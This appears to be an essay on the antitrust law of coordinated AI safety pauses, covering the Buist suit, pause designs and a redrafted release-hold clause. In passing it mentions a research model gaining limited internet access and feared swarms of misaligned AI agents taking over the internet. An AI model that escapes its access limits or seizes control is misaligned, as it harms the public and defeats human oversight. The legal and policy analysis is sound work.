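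Harm to outsiders doesn't distinguish the cases well, because a bridge can also fall on people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the safety defense. Scale is a better distinction. After a bridge collapses, the victims can sue, the state can take away the engineer's license, and other engineers can learn from the mistake. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent if the damage would be more than the company could pay.

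The labs could add that none of them can solve the problem alone. Felstead cites a paper by Amanda Askell and others, who describe the race as a collective action problem: every company might be better off if all were careful, but each has a reason to defect. But price fixing has the same structure. The pipe makers in Addyston would all have preferred high prices, and each had a reason to undercut the others. The labs differ in claiming that the public would benefit too, and a judge would have to find some way to test that claim.

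Suppose that a hold costs subscribers $300 million. The labs' expert testifies that the hold lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000, which makes it worth $1 billion. The plaintiffs' expert thinks the reduction is 1 in 100,000, which makes it worth only $100 million. The judge's answer depends on which probability is right, and nobody has the data to settle that. This is very close to what Taft called a sea of doubt. The problem gets worse when the companies that supply the evidence would also profit from less competition.

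Courts have sometimes considered social benefits. In 1993 the Third Circuit reviewed an agreement among leading universities, including MIT, not to compete for students by offering more financial aid. It told the trial court to consider MIT's argument that the agreement freed money for poorer students and so gave more of them a choice of universities. This is the most useful precedent for the labs on this point, but it concerned charitable aid by nonprofits. The court could also describe the benefit as wider choice for students, whereas a release hold by commercial companies narrows choice, at least for a time.

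The safer argument is that joint testing makes the labs' products more reliable, but this supports the tests much more than the hold. If customers care about reliability and can see the results, a lab that sells a failing model will lose business even without an agreement to hold it back.

### Pause designs by legal exposure

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test stops work on the model, and on similar models at other labs, until someone has reduced the danger and the models meet a safety threshold agreed in advance. The legal risk depends mostly on how firmly the developers commit themselves to this:

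| Design | What a lab promises | Antitrust exposure | Weakness for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Nothing to its competitors | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors can carry on |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | To pause when the auditor tells it to | Uncertain, and higher if one lab's failure stops another | Labs may refuse to sign unless the others do |
| Mutual commitments | To pause under terms agreed with its competitors | Highest, with a risk of per se treatment | Labs are tempted to cheat |
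| Legal duty | Nothing, because the law decides | Low for conduct that the law requires | Congress has to act first |

A lab can pause unilaterally. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they would not object to such a decision. But Felstead doubts that a single lab's pause would achieve much, and quotes Anthropic's warning that it would mainly change which company was ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

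A lab must also be careful how it describes a unilateral pause. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a statement is honest and may be useful to policymakers, but because it depends on what competitors do, a plaintiff could call it an invitation to coordinate. A lab would be safer announcing its own threshold and applying it whatever the others decide.

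Separate contracts with an auditor can work in two ways. In one, each lab agrees to stop only if its own model fails. In the other, which is closer to the original scheme, one lab's failure also stops similar work at other labs. If the auditor finds that Lab A's model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, it orders Lab B to stop too, although nobody has found fault with Lab B's model. Lab B's customers then lose a product because a competitor's model failed a test, which is why Felstead likens such contracts to coordination.

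A mutual commitment to pause is more likely to hold if the labs write down what triggers it, check on one another and punish anyone who cheats. But as Felstead points out, those features would also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Vaguer terms would be harder to prove in court but easier for a lab to ignore.

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step avoid much of this because they don't decide when competitors may release a model. They check whether a company is keeping its own safety commitments, and they report incidents. Several labs could hire the same evaluator without agreeing on any pause, though they would have to make sure it did not pass one lab's release plans to another.

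Felstead regards legislation as the cleanest answer. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, a lab that obeyed it would not be conspiring with anyone. Amodei (2026) has since outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. In the same November essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily and unilaterally. He also revised the second step of his September plan, which had called for the companies to coordinate, so that "democratic governments and industry" would work together. This is a safer description, although government involvement helps the companies most when a law requires or authorizes what they do.

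### The debate over an exemption

Amodei's "narrow waiver" would have been of limited use if only the federal agencies granted it, because the four subscribers could still have sued. Immunity from private suits has to come from Congress. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on the subject in July 2026. By October the companies were seeking a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

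The case for some protection is that companies may avoid useful safety work if a mistake could lead to years of litigation and triple damages. Congress has granted narrow protection before. After the government sued the universities over financial aid, Congress let colleges that admitted students without regard to their finances agree on common principles for measuring need. It renewed this temporary exemption several times, then let it expire in 2022.

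Few people in power seem willing to do the same for AI companies. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. The Associated Press reports that President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a conspiracy. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman has questioned the companies' sincerity, and the administration called their request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep out competitors.

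The administration also likes the competition that a slowdown would reduce. In March, White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch called it "a blessing" that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was arguing that enforcers should leave the industry alone, but opponents of an exemption could use the same reasoning.

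On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of that day's White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can do all of this without agreeing on release dates with its competitors, so the accord gives little support to a coordinated slowdown.

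Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, but for different reasons. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the leading developers had already shown that their incentives don't protect the public. Another thought agencies lacked the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and feared that advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment. That expert wanted guidance instead, because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one was open to an exemption, and said any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance to prevent "a slippery slope."

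Guidance could help labs that want to share tests or briefly delay a release, but it couldn't make a general slowdown legally safe, because a court would still have to apply the engineers' case.

### Clause G as drafted

Clause G is narrower than the agreement alleged in *Buist* because it affects only models that have failed a joint test. But it is a written promise among competitors, so a plaintiff could easily prove the agreement. It also restricts products outside the venture, so the labs must show how it helps the program operate, as PolyGram had to.

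The labs would struggle to show that the hold is connected to the research, since it begins when the test is over. The researchers already have their result, and they can study the failure whether or not the model is on sale. The hold may protect the public, but after *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, that does little to make up for the lack of a connection to the research.

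The terms make the clause even harder to defend. It applies to a failure on any joint test, so a model that gives rude answers could face the same hold as one that helps attackers. It also sets no deadline and gives the developer no right to a retest. Suppose a model fails on May 1 and its developer fixes the problem by May 20. One of the other labs plans to launch a competing model on June 10 and says it needs more time to think. The developer can't release its model, even if the joint team agrees the danger is gone.

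All three competitors have to consent to a release. If each independently had an 80% chance of consenting, the developer would have only a 51% chance of getting permission. An honest disagreement about risk could therefore block a release as easily as a selfish vote could, and a court would find it hard to tell the two apart.

The members could give the decision to independent experts instead. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest and might produce better decisions, but the labs would still have promised one another to obey them. A deadline would help too by limiting the harm. Neither change explains why the research needs a hold after the test has ended.

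A version that protects the test itself might read:

> Each member decides which unreleased models to submit for joint testing. It will not release a submitted model until the test ends or 21 days have passed, whichever comes first. The joint team gives the results to that member, which alone decides whether and when to release the model. Members may not discuss one another's future release dates.

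Under this version, competitors have no veto and no lab has to delay a model it doesn't submit. The labs could say the hold keeps the joint team from wasting time on tests that come too late. They would need records of how long the tests take, because a 21-day limit would look excessive if most tests finished in nine days. A plaintiff might suggest that the program simply stop testing any model whose developer releases it early. The labs would have to explain why that wasn't enough, perhaps because the team would already have done most of the work by then.

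The new clause removes the power to hold back a release, which is probably what a safety researcher valued most in the old one. A lab could read a report that its model helps people plan cyberattacks and release the model the next day. The other members could not stop the release, though the program could publish its findings once the embargo allowed, and anyone in the program could report a serious danger to the authorities.

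Each lab could also adopt its own public policy of never releasing a model that fails certain tests. If one lab chose a limit of 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 and another chose 10, they would still be competing on safety. If all four met, agreed on 5 and announced the policies as independent in the same week, a plaintiff would argue that they had recreated clause G.
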